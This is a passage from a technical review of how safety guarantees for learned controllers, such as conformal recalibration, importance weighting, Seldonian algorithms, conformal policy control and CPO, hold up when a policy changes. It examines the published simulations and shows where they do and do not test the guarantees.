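The results of both methods in their inventors' simulations depend largely on how the errors respond when the margin changes. If a smaller margin leads to larger errors, a margin based on the old policy's runs is too small for the new policy, so the allowance in the rule with κ is necessary. A rule without any allowance does just as well if a smaller margin leaves the errors unchanged or reduces them.

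Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues ran five simulations of the rule with κ, two in the pedestrian paper and three in the 2026 paper on robust controllers. All five permit failure in 10% of runs.

| Simulation | Calibration runs per round | Test runs per round | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 1,000 | not stated | not stated |
| Maze | 200 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Pendulum | 200 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Six quadcopters | 200 | 100 | 0.6 |
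| One quadcopter | 300 | 200 | 0.6 |

They compare this corrected rule with plain recalibration, which does not correct for the policy change, and with *one-time calibration*, which keeps the first calibrated value throughout.

### When a smaller margin means larger errors

The car's predictor assumes that the pedestrian walks straight ahead and ignores the car, but in the simulation the pedestrian moves away from the car at a speed of 1/(1 + s²), where s is the distance between them. The speed is 0.1 at a distance of 3 and 0.37 at 1.3. The first margin is the largest allowed, so the car stays well clear at first, the pedestrian barely reacts, and the prediction errors are small. If the planner then uses these errors as its new margin, the car passes much closer and the errors grow.

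Under plain recalibration, coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had settled. Coverage also collapsed to near zero under two rules that kept a margin of about 0.54, one that calibrated only once and one that used a margin from runs without interaction between car and pedestrian. The corrected margin settled near 0.78, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues report that its coverage and safety rate both stayed at the 90% target. The more exact version of the rule gave almost the same result, with a margin of 0.80 instead of 0.78 in round 3. The rules with the smaller margins let the car reach its goal at a lower cost.

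Coverage can fall so far here because the runs are very similar. The car follows a fixed plan, and by the end of a run the pedestrian's random movement adds up to a standard deviation of only about 0.11 distance units in each direction. The rest of the error is the push from the car, which is nearly the same every time. If a new plan increases the push by 0.4, coverage drops from 90% to roughly 1%.

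Coverage near zero doesn't necessarily mean many collisions, though. The predictor mainly fails to account for the pedestrian's retreat from the car, so most of the error comes from the pedestrian being farther from the car than predicted. This error can still be dangerous, because a pedestrian delayed by the car may still be in the way when the car turns back toward its goal. The pedestrian paper plots the safety rates of the uncorrected rules but gives no numbers for them, and it explains the rules' failure only in terms of coverage.

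Plain recalibration failed badly in this simulation, so the corrected rule passed a demanding test of coverage. But the result supports only the κ that the simulation used, not the worst-case formula for deriving κ. The formula gives a κ of at least 38, with which three updates would have moved the margin less than 8% of the way to its final value. The actual margin had almost reached its final value by round 3, so the simulation must have used a far smaller κ.

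In the maze, a robot has to pass 17 round obstacles on its way to a goal. Close to an obstacle, a disturbance missing from the robot's model turns the robot's motion by 10 to 32 degrees. The constraint is to stay outside a safety zone around each obstacle, with a radius 25% larger than the obstacle's. The main text of the 2026 paper gives coverage figures without specifying which rounds they describe, but the appendix gives the same figures as results for the last of 20 rounds.

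| Rule | Final margin | Coverage | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | not stated | 26.2% |
| One-time calibration | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Plain recalibration | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Corrected rule | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The error exceeded the margin in 64 of 500 runs, giving coverage of 87.2%. If the true coverage were exactly 90%, only about 2.5% of such tests would have 64 or more of these runs, so the margin almost certainly falls short of the target. The shortfall must come from the update and not from an unlucky calibration set. A nested guarantee with δ = 0.05 allows one in twenty margins to fall short, so one bad margin would not refute it. But with 200 calibration runs, the margin is the third-largest error, and if the new policy had the same error distribution as the old one, fewer than one in a million such margins would have coverage below 90%.

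All three margins kept the robot safe in all 500 runs, which puts the rate of unsafe runs below 0.6% at 95% confidence. The robot probably stayed safe under all three because they are so similar. The one-time margin is less than 6% below the corrected one, but the errors cluster so tightly that they exceed it in a third of the runs. These runs count as uncovered however slightly the error exceeds the margin.

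If the error exceeds the margin by e, the control barrier function keeps the robot from entering the safety zone by more than about e/γ, because from that depth on the controller pushes it outward at least as fast as the excess error pushes it inward. In the maze γ is 10. Even with the one-time margin, the excess is probably below 0.2 in nearly all runs, so the robot could go at most 2 cm too far, and only if the error pointed straight at the obstacle while the robot was already at the edge. With no margin, the whole error of about 2.4 counts as excess and the limit is 24 cm. The maze can therefore show that some margin is necessary, but its safety rate can't show which of these three is best.

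The maze data also allow a rough check of κ. The calibrated error was 2.246 when the margin was about 2.75, and it must have been close to 2.38 when the margin settled at that same value. The error therefore changed by 0.36 per unit of margin, slightly more than the κ of 0.3, which is supposed to be an upper limit for every run. Sampling error could explain the difference, since each value depends on the third-largest of 200 errors, but these figures don't suggest that 0.3 was a cautious choice.

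### When a smaller margin does no harm

The pendulum simulation uses a set-up that Hsu and Tsukamoto designed to demonstrate one-time calibration. A motor has to bring a pendulum upright and keep its distance from that position within a shrinking bound. The controller uses a learned model that approximates the pendulum's motion with a cubic polynomial.

After ten rounds, the corrected margin was 0.5282, compared with 0.5272 for plain recalibration and 0.5271 for one-time calibration. Coverage was 100%, 99% and 98%, respectively. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the higher coverage as an advantage for the corrected rule, but the difference is one or two runs out of 100. Every run stayed within the bound with any of the three margins, compared with only 36% of runs with no margin.

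The rule would produce the same tiny difference between the margins if the errors didn't depend on the policy at all. The corrected margin started at 2. With κ = 0.8 and a constant calibrated value, each update leaves 4/9 of the distance to that value. After nine updates the remaining distance is 0.001, which matches the reported difference. The errors probably depend so little on the policy because the learned model can represent the motor's effect exactly and gets only the pull of gravity slightly wrong. The error then depends mainly on the pendulum's angle, which the controller can't change at the start of a run. This simulation could have revealed a programming mistake or a bad calibration, but it couldn't test whether the allowance for a policy change is large enough, because the change had almost no effect.

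In the six-quadcopter simulation, one aircraft flies to a goal among the others, and a safety filter corrects its actions using the current margin. The collision distance is 11.5 cm. The margin started at 8 m, fell to 3.82 m after one update, and reached 1.02 m in round 5. The reward for progress toward the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The corrected rule's coverage stayed above 90%, and no aircraft collided in any test run under any of the four rules.

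Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute the perfect safety rate to the other five aircraft, which all trained together with the same policy and the same penalty for collisions. They therefore keep out of the way whatever margin the first aircraft uses, so the safety rate couldn't show whether one rule was safer than another. One hundred runs without a collision are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

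The margins show that the errors shrank as the policy was updated. The first calibrated value was about 1.31 m, and the corrected rule never sets a margin below the current calibrated value, so the margin could reach 1.02 m only if the errors had fallen. When errors shrink along with the margin, the value calibrated on the previous policy is large enough for the updated one, and plain recalibration does not need the allowance.

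Plain recalibration also earned a lower reward than the corrected rule, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the corrected rule's smaller final margin. This result is harder to explain, because in theory both rules settle at the same fixed point, which is unique if κ is below 1. Either the difference is sampling error, or the errors are more sensitive to the margin than κ = 0.6 allows. The paper does not derive the value 0.6, which is too high for the convergence theorem (κ below 1/3) but within the range of the safety guarantee for each round.

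The program also departs from the theorem in how it combines the five aircraft. It calibrates a margin for each one and uses the largest, so that safety "holds simultaneously for all agents". But if each aircraft stays within the margin in 90% of runs, all five may do so in as few as 50%. With 200 calibration runs, the formula gives wider margins than 90% coverage requires. Each margin covers 98.5% of runs on average, so all five hold together in at least 92.5%. With several thousand calibration runs, most of that extra width would disappear, and joint coverage could fall below 90%. One remedy is to score each run by the largest error of any aircraft, a special case of the mission score that Cherenson and Panagou use for robot teams.

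The simulation with a single quadcopter shows the harm an unnecessarily large margin can do. The aircraft has to fly through a corridor between columns with a radius of 2 m. With a large margin, it keeps stopping in front of areas that the filter forbids, and its model is least accurate during such sudden changes of speed. The large margin thus produces large errors, which seem to justify it. One-time calibration fixed the margin at 0.671, and the aircraft got stuck. The corrected rule reached a smaller margin that let the aircraft through at the required distance from the columns. One-time calibration had no way to reduce the margin, which recalibration can do even without κ.

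### Two and three vehicles

Binny and Dixit test the other method, which starts from a margin of zero and recalibrates until the margin settles. Their vehicles start on a circle with goals roughly opposite, so their paths cross in the middle. Each vehicle predicts the others' positions up to ten steps ahead with a neural network, and the planner has a separate margin for each step. Only one vehicle uses margins in the two-vehicle simulations, but all of them do in the three-vehicle simulations.

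One-time calibration uses all 1,000 calibration runs at once, and the iterative method spreads the same number over four rounds. A third variant also retrains the predictor in every round. The table shows the results of 200 test runs for each method. A *miss* is a vehicle position outside the predicted region, and a run succeeds if the first vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without any collisions.

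| Method | Misses | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two vehicles, target 15%** | | | |
| No margin | not applicable | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| One-time calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Iterative | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Iterative with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| **Three vehicles, target 10%** | | | |
| No margin | not applicable | 35.17% | 24.5% |
| One-time calibration | 40.4% | 2.33% | 88.5% |
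| Iterative | 11.03% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Iterative with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, one-time calibration set such a large margin that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other until time ran out. With three, it was not cautious enough and missed four times as often as the target allows. A designer who had tested only two vehicles would have concluded that one-time calibration errs on the safe side.

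In the three-vehicle simulation, coverage again failed badly but safety did not. The collision rate of 2.33% is 14 out of 600, which suggests that Binny and Dixit counted each vehicle in each run, although they define the rate per run. If so, the 14 vehicles collided in five to seven of the 200 runs. Even seven would put the failure rate below about 6.5% at 95% confidence, well within the 10% limit. The iterative method's lower rate corresponds to collisions in two or three runs, too few to show that the method is safer.

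Binny and Dixit define the miss rate as a share of individual predictions, whereas a safety guarantee concerns whole runs. The published rates for each look-ahead step are all multiples of 1/200 with two vehicles and of 1/600 with three, so the program apparently counts at most one miss per vehicle, run and look-ahead step. This is closer to what a guarantee for whole runs covers, but the headline rate averages over the ten steps, and the safety argument is valid only if all ten margins hold.

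For the iterative method with three vehicles, the average miss rate of 11.03% is compatible with a true rate of 10%, since the sampling error is at least one percentage point. The highest rate at any single step is 12.67%. The share of vehicles with at least one miss during a run would be 12.67% if misses at different steps overlapped as much as possible, and 69% if they were independent. The published figures don't include the actual share, so they can't confirm that the margins hold for entire runs.

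The early rounds of the two-vehicle test show the risk of a method that protects only the final policy. The first nonzero margin was large because it came from runs in which the vehicles often got in each other's way, and the miss rate was 0.2%. The vehicles then gave each other more room and the errors fell, so the next margin was too small. The miss rate rose to 16.6%, and the collision rate was 6.5%. By round 4, the collision rate had fallen to 0.5%.

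With three vehicles, the result also depends on when the loop stops. Binny and Dixit let it run past its stopping point with smoothing weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The margins oscillated, most strongly with the higher weights, which let the margin move furthest in each round. From round 2 to round 3, misses rose from 9.78% to 11.9% and the success rate fell from 89.5% to 81%. Binny and Dixit suggest that the round 2 margins may lie near a fixed point, which is a reasonable guess. But a designer who picks round 2 because of its test results has to test it again on new runs, as with any checkpoint chosen this way.

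The convergence theorem assumes that the system is insensitive enough, so these results can't refute it. The oscillations suggest that the three-vehicle system doesn't meet that assumption. The good results after retraining don't show how much recalibration helped, because a better predictor makes smaller errors whatever rule sets the margin.

### What a more demanding test would vary

In the maze and with the six quadcopters, every rule with a margin scored 100% on safety, so the safety rate can't distinguish between those rules. A harder quadcopter test would replace some of the other aircraft with ones that don't give way or have learned to take advantage of cautious neighbours. In a harder pedestrian simulation, some pedestrians could speed up to cross in front of the car. Errors in predicting their movements would then tend to be in the dangerous direction, and a loss of coverage would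 be more likely to end in a collision. The wrong-sign example proves that plain recalibration can make a system unsafe, but no simulation here demonstrates this in a less artificial system.

All five simulations of the corrected rule started with a larger margin than necessary, so apart from small adjustments they tested only how the rule shrinks a margin. When the calibrated value exceeds the current margin, the rule raises the margin by 1/(1 − κ) times the difference, a factor of 2.5 for κ = 0.6 and 5 for κ = 0.8. If the calibrated value is 1 m above the quadcopter's margin, the rule raises that margin by 2.5 m, and the filter may no longer find a safe action. A simulation that starts with a clearly too small margin would show whether the rule recovers or leaves the controller without a solution.

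A test should also vary κ, since the guarantee depends on it and four of the five simulations use values that the papers don't derive. The tester could run the pedestrian simulation with half and twice the chosen value and record the coverage after each update. If coverage stays above 90% with κ = 0, the simulation does not test the choice of κ. If coverage falls below 90% at half the chosen value but not at the full value, the choice was about right for that simulation. Replaying the same random disturbances under the old and new policies would measure the sensitivity directly.

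Finally, δ remains untested, because neither paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues reports repeating a series of rounds with fresh calibration runs, and the maze and pendulum tables give only the last round. Each round is a new trial of the guarantee, so reporting every round would require no extra runs. If the chance of a bad margin is the same in every round, three series of 20 rounds with no bad margins would confirm at 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%. For the maze, that takes 42,000 runs, including 500 test runs per round as in the existing experiment. Those 500 runs are enough to recognise a margin with 99.8% coverage as good, but a margin with coverage close to 90% would need several thousand.

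## Can runs of the old policy vouch for an untested new one?

The rule with κ assumes a limit on how strongly pedestrians react when the car behaves differently. Another approach works without that assumption by estimating the new policy's failure rate from the old policy's runs, provided the old policy sometimes did by chance what the new one would do more often.

### Weighting the old runs

Suppose a car makes one decision per run, whether to brake for the pedestrian or pass in front. The old policy brakes with probability 0.8, and an untested new policy brakes with probability 0.5. *Importance weighting* gives each old run a weight equal to the new policy's probability of the action taken, divided by the old policy's probability.

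| Action | Old runs | Violations | Weight | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 800 | 8 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 5 |
| Pass | 200 | 20 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 50 |

The old policy failed in 2.8% of runs, and the new one is estimated to fail in 5.5%. The calculation needs no model of the pedestrian because, once the car brakes, any given pedestrian response is equally likely under both policies, so its probability cancels out of the ratio.

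Runs of the old policy can be used to evaluate the new one only if the designer knows both policies' action probabilities and the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one would take. The fixed plan of 50 velocities in the pedestrian simulation fails the second condition. It never deviates, so its runs contain no evidence about any other plan.

### Why long runs are a problem

A run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its decisions. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size is the number of runs divided by their average squared weight. In this example, the average squared weight grows by 4% per step.

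| Decisions per run | Average squared weight | 1,000 old runs are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 960 runs |
| 50 | 7.1 | 140 runs |
| 100 | 50 | 20 runs |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁷ | less than one run |

With 1,000 decisions, half the runs have a weight below roughly a billionth. The weights average 1 in theory, but only because extremely rare runs have enormous weights, and a real dataset almost never contains such runs. The estimated failure rate will therefore nearly always be close to zero, however dangerous the new policy is.

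In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove that under mild assumptions the variance of this estimate always grows exponentially with the length of the run. They also analyse two common remedies. Per-decision weighting multiplies each step's reward or cost only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't have affected it. Stationary weighting replaces the product with a single ratio, which compares how often the two policies reach a given state and take a given action there.

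In some cases these remedies reduce the variance's growth from exponential to quadratic in the run length. But neither is always better than the plain method. In one two-step example, the variance is 0.23 for plain weighting, 0.27 for per-decision weighting and 0.32 for stationary weighting. Stationary weighting also requires the ratio of how often the new and old policies would reach each state, which depends on how the world responds. Liu and colleagues assume this ratio is known, but a designer would have to estimate it.

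### Rare actions and bold candidates

Even with one decision per run, the estimate can be badly wrong if the new policy favours an action that the old one rarely took. Suppose the old policy passes in front of the pedestrian once in 1,000 runs, the new one does so half the time, and both brake otherwise. If 40% of passes and 1% of braking attempts end in a violation, the new policy's true violation rate is 20.5%.

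The estimates are correct on average, but in 67% of datasets with 1,000 old runs, no pass goes wrong, and the dangerous policy looks very safe, with an estimated failure rate of about 0.5%. In the other datasets, each failed pass has a weight of 500, which adds 50 percentage points to the estimate.

Comparing several candidates makes this worse. Suppose five candidates are equally dangerous, and each relies on a different manoeuvre that the old policy tried once in 1,000 runs. At least one of them will look safe in more than 99% of datasets. As the first section noted, Prinster and colleagues warn against picking the boldest candidate. They connect this selection bias to the *optimizer's curse*, a result from decision theory that the option with the best estimate tends to be overestimated, even if every estimate is right on average.

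Estimating the share of safe runs instead of unsafe ones is a simple protection against missing evidence. In 37% of the datasets above, the old policy never passes. The weighted share of unsafe runs is then 0.5%, but the weighted share of safe runs is only 49.5%. The missing 50% corresponds to the new policy's passes, which the data don't cover. A designer who requires a high lower bound on the safety rate will reject the new policy, while one who only checks for a low failure rate will accept it.

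*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes an algorithm that checks each new policy before release, using runs of the previously deployed policy. It uses a t-test to compute an upper bound on the weighted safety estimate. Such a bound can be far too low if the data contain none of the rare, heavily weighted failures.

### A safety test on held-out runs

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built an algorithm that deals with both problems. It takes a set of old runs, a minimum performance and a δ, and it works in three steps:

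1. Put one fifth of the runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a single candidate that should perform well and pass the test.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's average reward, at confidence 1−δ. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum, and otherwise report "no solution found".

Testing only one candidate removes the selection bias and keeps the permitted error from adding up over several tests.

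Rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the strictest version of the lower bound caps every weighted reward at a threshold. The cap can only lower the estimate, so a few enormous weights can't make a policy look good. The same researchers had published this bound earlier that year in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it is very cautious. Two alternatives, a t-test and a bootstrap (which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data), require fewer runs but are only approximately valid.

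Mountain Car is a standard simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 50 runs, the strict bound never led to a change in the policy. It led to an improvement with 900 runs, or with 400 if the search for a candidate limited how far the policy could move from the old one. The bootstrap could certify improvements with as few as 50 runs. With 5,000 runs, all three versions found an optimal policy.

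"Safe" in this paper means only that the average reward doesn't fall below the minimum. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to other definitions of harm. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which must not exceed zero, and the algorithm must satisfy

P(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

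They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The probability in their guarantee is over the dataset, as in the outer part of the nested guarantee from the first section. An algorithm that reports "no solution found" hasn't violated the Seldonian guarantee.

### How to test such an algorithm

As with the nested guarantees, δ applies to the whole procedure, so a tester has to generate many datasets with the old policy, run the complete algorithm on each, and compare δ with the share of datasets that lead to a bad policy.

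The failure rate must be calculated over all datasets, including those for which the algorithm found no solution. Suppose an algorithm returns a new policy for 6% of datasets, and two thirds of those policies are bad. It returns a bad policy for only 4% of datasets, so it meets the guarantee with δ = 0.05, but nobody should trust a policy it returns. A test should therefore report both how often the algorithm returns a policy and how often it returns a bad one.

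The 2019 paper reports tests of a Seldonian algorithm on a simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes. The policy calculates how much insulin a person should inject before a meal, and each run is one day in a detailed simulator of human metabolism. A new policy counts as bad if it makes low blood sugar more common than under the initial treatment. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a bad policy, and it was able to improve the treatment with one to five months of data. An otherwise similar algorithm without the safety test often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this.

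With no bad policies in 200 trials, the error rate in this simulator is below 1.5% at 95% confidence, well within the 5% guarantee. This doesn't show that the treatment is safe in absolute terms, because the comparison is with the initial policy.

A second experiment in that paper used 250 trials to compare algorithms that predict students' grades under five definitions of fairness. Only the Seldonian algorithms, including versions that rely on approximate bounds, reliably enforced all five. The experiment covers classifiers rather than controllers, but it has the right form for testing safety guarantees.

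The evidence from 2015 is harder to interpret. With δ = 0.05, Thomas and colleagues found no bad policies in a small grid world or a simulated advertising task, and an error rate below 0.6% in Mountain Car. The advertising result comes from ten trials, so up to 26% of such trials could still contain a bad policy. The Mountain Car result comes from 100 trials, each with up to 18 updates. One bad trial in 100 would be 1%, so if there were any errors, the 0.6% must refer to individual decisions. At that rate, as many as a tenth of the trials could contain a bad policy.

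The paper also gave 2δ as the limit on the chance of a bad policy over k updates. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ, the usual sum for separate guarantees. The original experiments used a version of the algorithm that reuses old test runs in later tests, so even the corrected bound doesn't strictly apply to those experiments.

A separate check of the three bounds is more informative because it used 100,000 trials. Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a distribution with a long upper tail, as weighted rewards often have, and computed 95% lower bounds on the mean. The bootstrap was wrong in about 5% of trials at every sample size, and the t-test's error rate rose toward 5% as the samples grew. The strict bound was never wrong, although a 95% bound may be wrong in up to 5% of trials. This extra caution explains why it needs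 so many runs.

### Later use of the safety test

Other researchers have mostly found that the method is reliable but rarely approves a new policy. In Mountain Car experiments, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that plain weighting couldn't be used to approve policies that differed much from the old one. The paper's method first predicts rewards with a learned model and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. This reduces variance when the model is good, and it led to much larger improvements.

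*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compares its method with high-confidence policy improvement, but runs the latter with δ set to 0.9 or 1, which means a confidence of 10% or zero. The comparison therefore measures performance and doesn't test the safety guarantee.

Holding out four fifths of the data also leaves only one fifth for choosing a policy. *SNPL* (2025) instead selects and tests policies on the same data. It adds random noise when narrowing down the candidates, which limits overfitting, and then widens the confidence bounds to allow for the remaining bias. If no candidate passes, it keeps the baseline policy. The proof of safety is asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee the error rate for a dataset of a given size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the original split and applies it to language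 models, with prompts as the data.

### Moderating a policy instead of rejecting it

A held-out test either accepts or rejects a policy, whereas Prinster and colleagues' *conformal policy control* moves the policy back toward the old one until runs of the old policy can support it. The guarantee covers expected loss, which is the failure rate if each violation counts as a loss of 1.

The method needs a safe policy whose true failure rate is at most α, runs of that policy, and a new policy trained in any way whatever. It caps the ratio of new to old action probabilities at a number β. (This β has nothing to do with the sensitivity of the same name in the section on carrying guarantees over.) The capped policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

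min(new probability, β × old probability)

Suppose the safe policy again brakes with probability 0.8, and the new policy brakes with probability 0.2. With β = 1, the formula gives 0.2 for braking and 0.2 for passing, so the capped policy does each half the time. A very small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

To choose β, the algorithm tries a list of values from the most cautious to the boldest. For each value, it computes the weighted failure rate over the old runs and one imaginary run, which ends in a violation and has the largest possible weight. The imaginary run stands for the next real one, whose outcome is still unknown. The table uses the 1,000 old runs from the first example.

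| β | Probability of braking | Probability of passing | Weighted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 8.6% |

If α is 6%, the algorithm stops at β = 2 and uses β = 1. The stopping rule reduces the selection bias. A bolder policy further down the list might appear to meet the limit because of a lucky estimate, but the algorithm stops before reaching it.

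With little data, the imaginary run has the most influence on the weighted failure rate. If the designer has only 20 old runs, of which 4 are passes and none are unsafe, the rate is 4.8% at β = 0.25 and 7.7% at β = 0.5. The algorithm then keeps the safe policy.

To act, the controller draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability β × old/new, capped at 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With β = 1, it accepts every proposal to brake and one in four proposals to pass. This produces the 50–50 policy without calculating its probabilities, which is useful when there are too many possible actions to list.

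### What conformal policy control guarantees

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss satisfies

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here B is the largest possible loss, and ε, the stability measure, is the average relative change in the chosen β when one old run is swapped for another. If a swap changes β from 1 to 2 in 5% of cases and leaves it the same in the rest, ε is 0.05.

The extra term can be large compared with a strict limit. For B = 1 and ε = 0.05, a limit of 20% becomes 24%, but a limit of 1% becomes about 6%. A designer who wants a failure rate near 1% therefore needs a very stable choice of β, which requires many old runs and closely spaced values on the list.

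The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over datasets, so a particular capped policy may exceed the limit. A Seldonian guarantee holds for each dataset with probability 1−δ, so it is more conservative.

The theorem also requires random policies with known action probabilities, and situations that come from the same distribution for both policies.

The program that Prinster and colleagues ran uses several approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. After the first round, the data come from a series of different policies, each of which depended on earlier data. The exact weights require a sum over all orderings of the data, and even 20 data points have more than two quintillion orderings. The program therefore treats the data as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. It also estimates the largest possible weight from a sample, which may miss the true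 maximum and give the imaginary run too little weight.

### Experiments with conformal policy control

In the hardest experiment, a small language model proposes sequences of 32 symbols, as a simplified version of protein design. A sequence is infeasible if it contains any forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols. After each of 20 rounds, the model trains on comparisons between better and worse sequences. Prinster and colleagues chose this training method because earlier work had found that it often leads models to produce infeasible sequences.

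The share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80% without control. With control, it followed the chosen limit, and the sequences still improved. Limits above 0.6 gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But a limit of 0.6 allows most outputs to fail, so this benefit is weak evidence about the failure rates that matter for a car.

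The other experiments used lower limits. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which records to add to its training data, and it tends to choose unusual ones, which are more often infeasible. On three datasets, about robot arm movements, aircraft noise and medical expenses, the method held the share of infeasible choices at the 20% limit while prediction errors fell. It started with only about ten calibration records, so the imaginary record alone accounted for at least 9 of the 20 percentage points allowed.

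In a search for the maximum of a two-dimensional function, the violation rate stayed well below the limit of 0.4. A standard method exceeded the limit at all three settings the researchers tried.

### From single choices to long control runs

None of these tasks involves physical control. Each choice is complete before anyone learns the outcome. A sequence of 32 symbols also counts as one choice, because nothing in the world reacts between one symbol and the next. The model can therefore write the whole sequence, compute its ratio and discard the sequence.

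A car can't draw a complete run and then reject it, because the pedestrian reacts at every step. Capping each step's ratio separately doesn't work either, because after the first unusual action, the car meets situations that the old policy rarely encountered. The controller would instead have to cap the product of all ratios so far, at every step of the run.

Such a cap allows the policy to change only slightly. With 1,000 old runs, none of them unsafe, and α = 0.1, the imaginary run reaches the limit by itself when its weight is about 111. If the controller spreads that weight evenly over 50 steps, no step's ratio can exceed 1.10, so an action that the old policy chose half the time can rise to at most 55%. Over 1,000 steps, it can rise to only 50.2%.

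The old policy must also behave randomly, which has its own risks. Suppose it adds normally distributed noise to each of 50 velocities. If a new plan shifts every velocity by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, 1,000 old runs are about as informative as 600 runs of the new plan. If the shift is half a standard deviation, the average squared importance weight is about 270,000, and 1,000 old runs are less informative than a single run of the new plan. More noise would support larger changes, but the old policy may then no longer be safe enough to serve as the reference.

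A simulation could measure this trade-off before any road test. The tester would run the pedestrian example with several levels of noise, let the algorithm choose a cap from each new set of runs of the old policy, and compare the capped policies' average failure rate with α. The test should also record how much faster the car reaches its goal, because an algorithm that always keeps the old policy would pass a test that measured only safety.

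## Do the cost limits of constrained reinforcement learning hold at every update?

Conformal policy control keeps a new policy close to the old one by capping ratios of action probabilities, which becomes impractical in long runs. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), the 2017 algorithm from the first section, also limits how far each update moves the policy, but it averages that distance over the states the old policy visits. Achiam and colleagues could therefore apply it to neural networks that control simulated robots for up to 1,000 steps per run, with a bound on the cost of every new policy.

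CPO first uses the latest runs to estimate the *cost advantage* of each action, which is the extra future cost the action leads to compared with the current policy's average choice in the same state. It then looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets two conditions:

- The estimated cost is at most d.
- The average difference between the old and new action probabilities is at most s, the step size. The measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With s = 0.01, an action that the old policy chose half the time can rise to about 57% in a typical state.

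The cost estimate assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. This is usually false, because of policy-induced shift. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error:

J_new ≤ d + √(2s) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

J_new is the new policy's expected discounted cost per run, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. The new policy's actions have an average cost advantage in each state, and ε is the largest absolute value of that average over all states.

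The second term is the slack, the amount by which the new policy may exceed the limit. For s = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the numerator is 0.014 and the denominator is 0.0001, so the slack is 140. With a typical limit of 25, the bound on the new policy's cost is 165. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing.

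| γ | Highest possible discounted cost | Slack for s = 0.01, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 140 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 563 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 14,100 |

The slack grows so quickly because 1 − γ affects it in two ways. Costs add up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and over those steps, small changes in the actions can lead the system into increasingly unfamiliar states.

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995, s = 0.01 and cost limits between 0.1 and 10 in their experiments. With these settings, the slack is below 10 only if ε is below 0.0018. An unsafe step has a cost of 1, so ε is too large if a policy adds 0.002 expected unsafe steps in even one state.

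Smaller steps would tighten the bound. Since ε also shrinks as the policies become more alike, the slack is roughly proportional to s. Reducing s by a factor of 56 would cut the slack from 140 to about 2.5, but each update would move the policy only about an eighth as far. Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update that counts the error term toward the limit. If the first policy is safe, this update would keep every later policy within the limit, but they expect its steps to be too small in practice.

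*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a successor to CPO, correctly describes CPO's guarantee as a bound on the worst-case size of a violation at each update. This is much weaker than guaranteeing no violations. The bound also holds only if the update problem has a solution. If one update leaves the policy far above the limit, there may be no safe policy within reach of the next update, in which case the theorem doesn't cover that update.

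### From CPO's theorem to its program

Besides the linear approximations mentioned in the first section, the program differs from the theorem in several ways:

- It estimates costs from 50,000 or 100,000 steps per update. For the humanoid robot, this can be as few as 50 runs.
- Neural networks help estimate the cost advantages. With one setting of the estimator, the program greatly overestimated how steeply the cost responds to changes in the policy, and it took unsafe steps.
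- It replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic approximation and solves the resulting equations only approximately.
- Before accepting an update, it shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold. This check uses the old policy's runs, so it can't detect problems in states that only the new policy reaches.
- If the update problem has no solution, the program ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces the cost.

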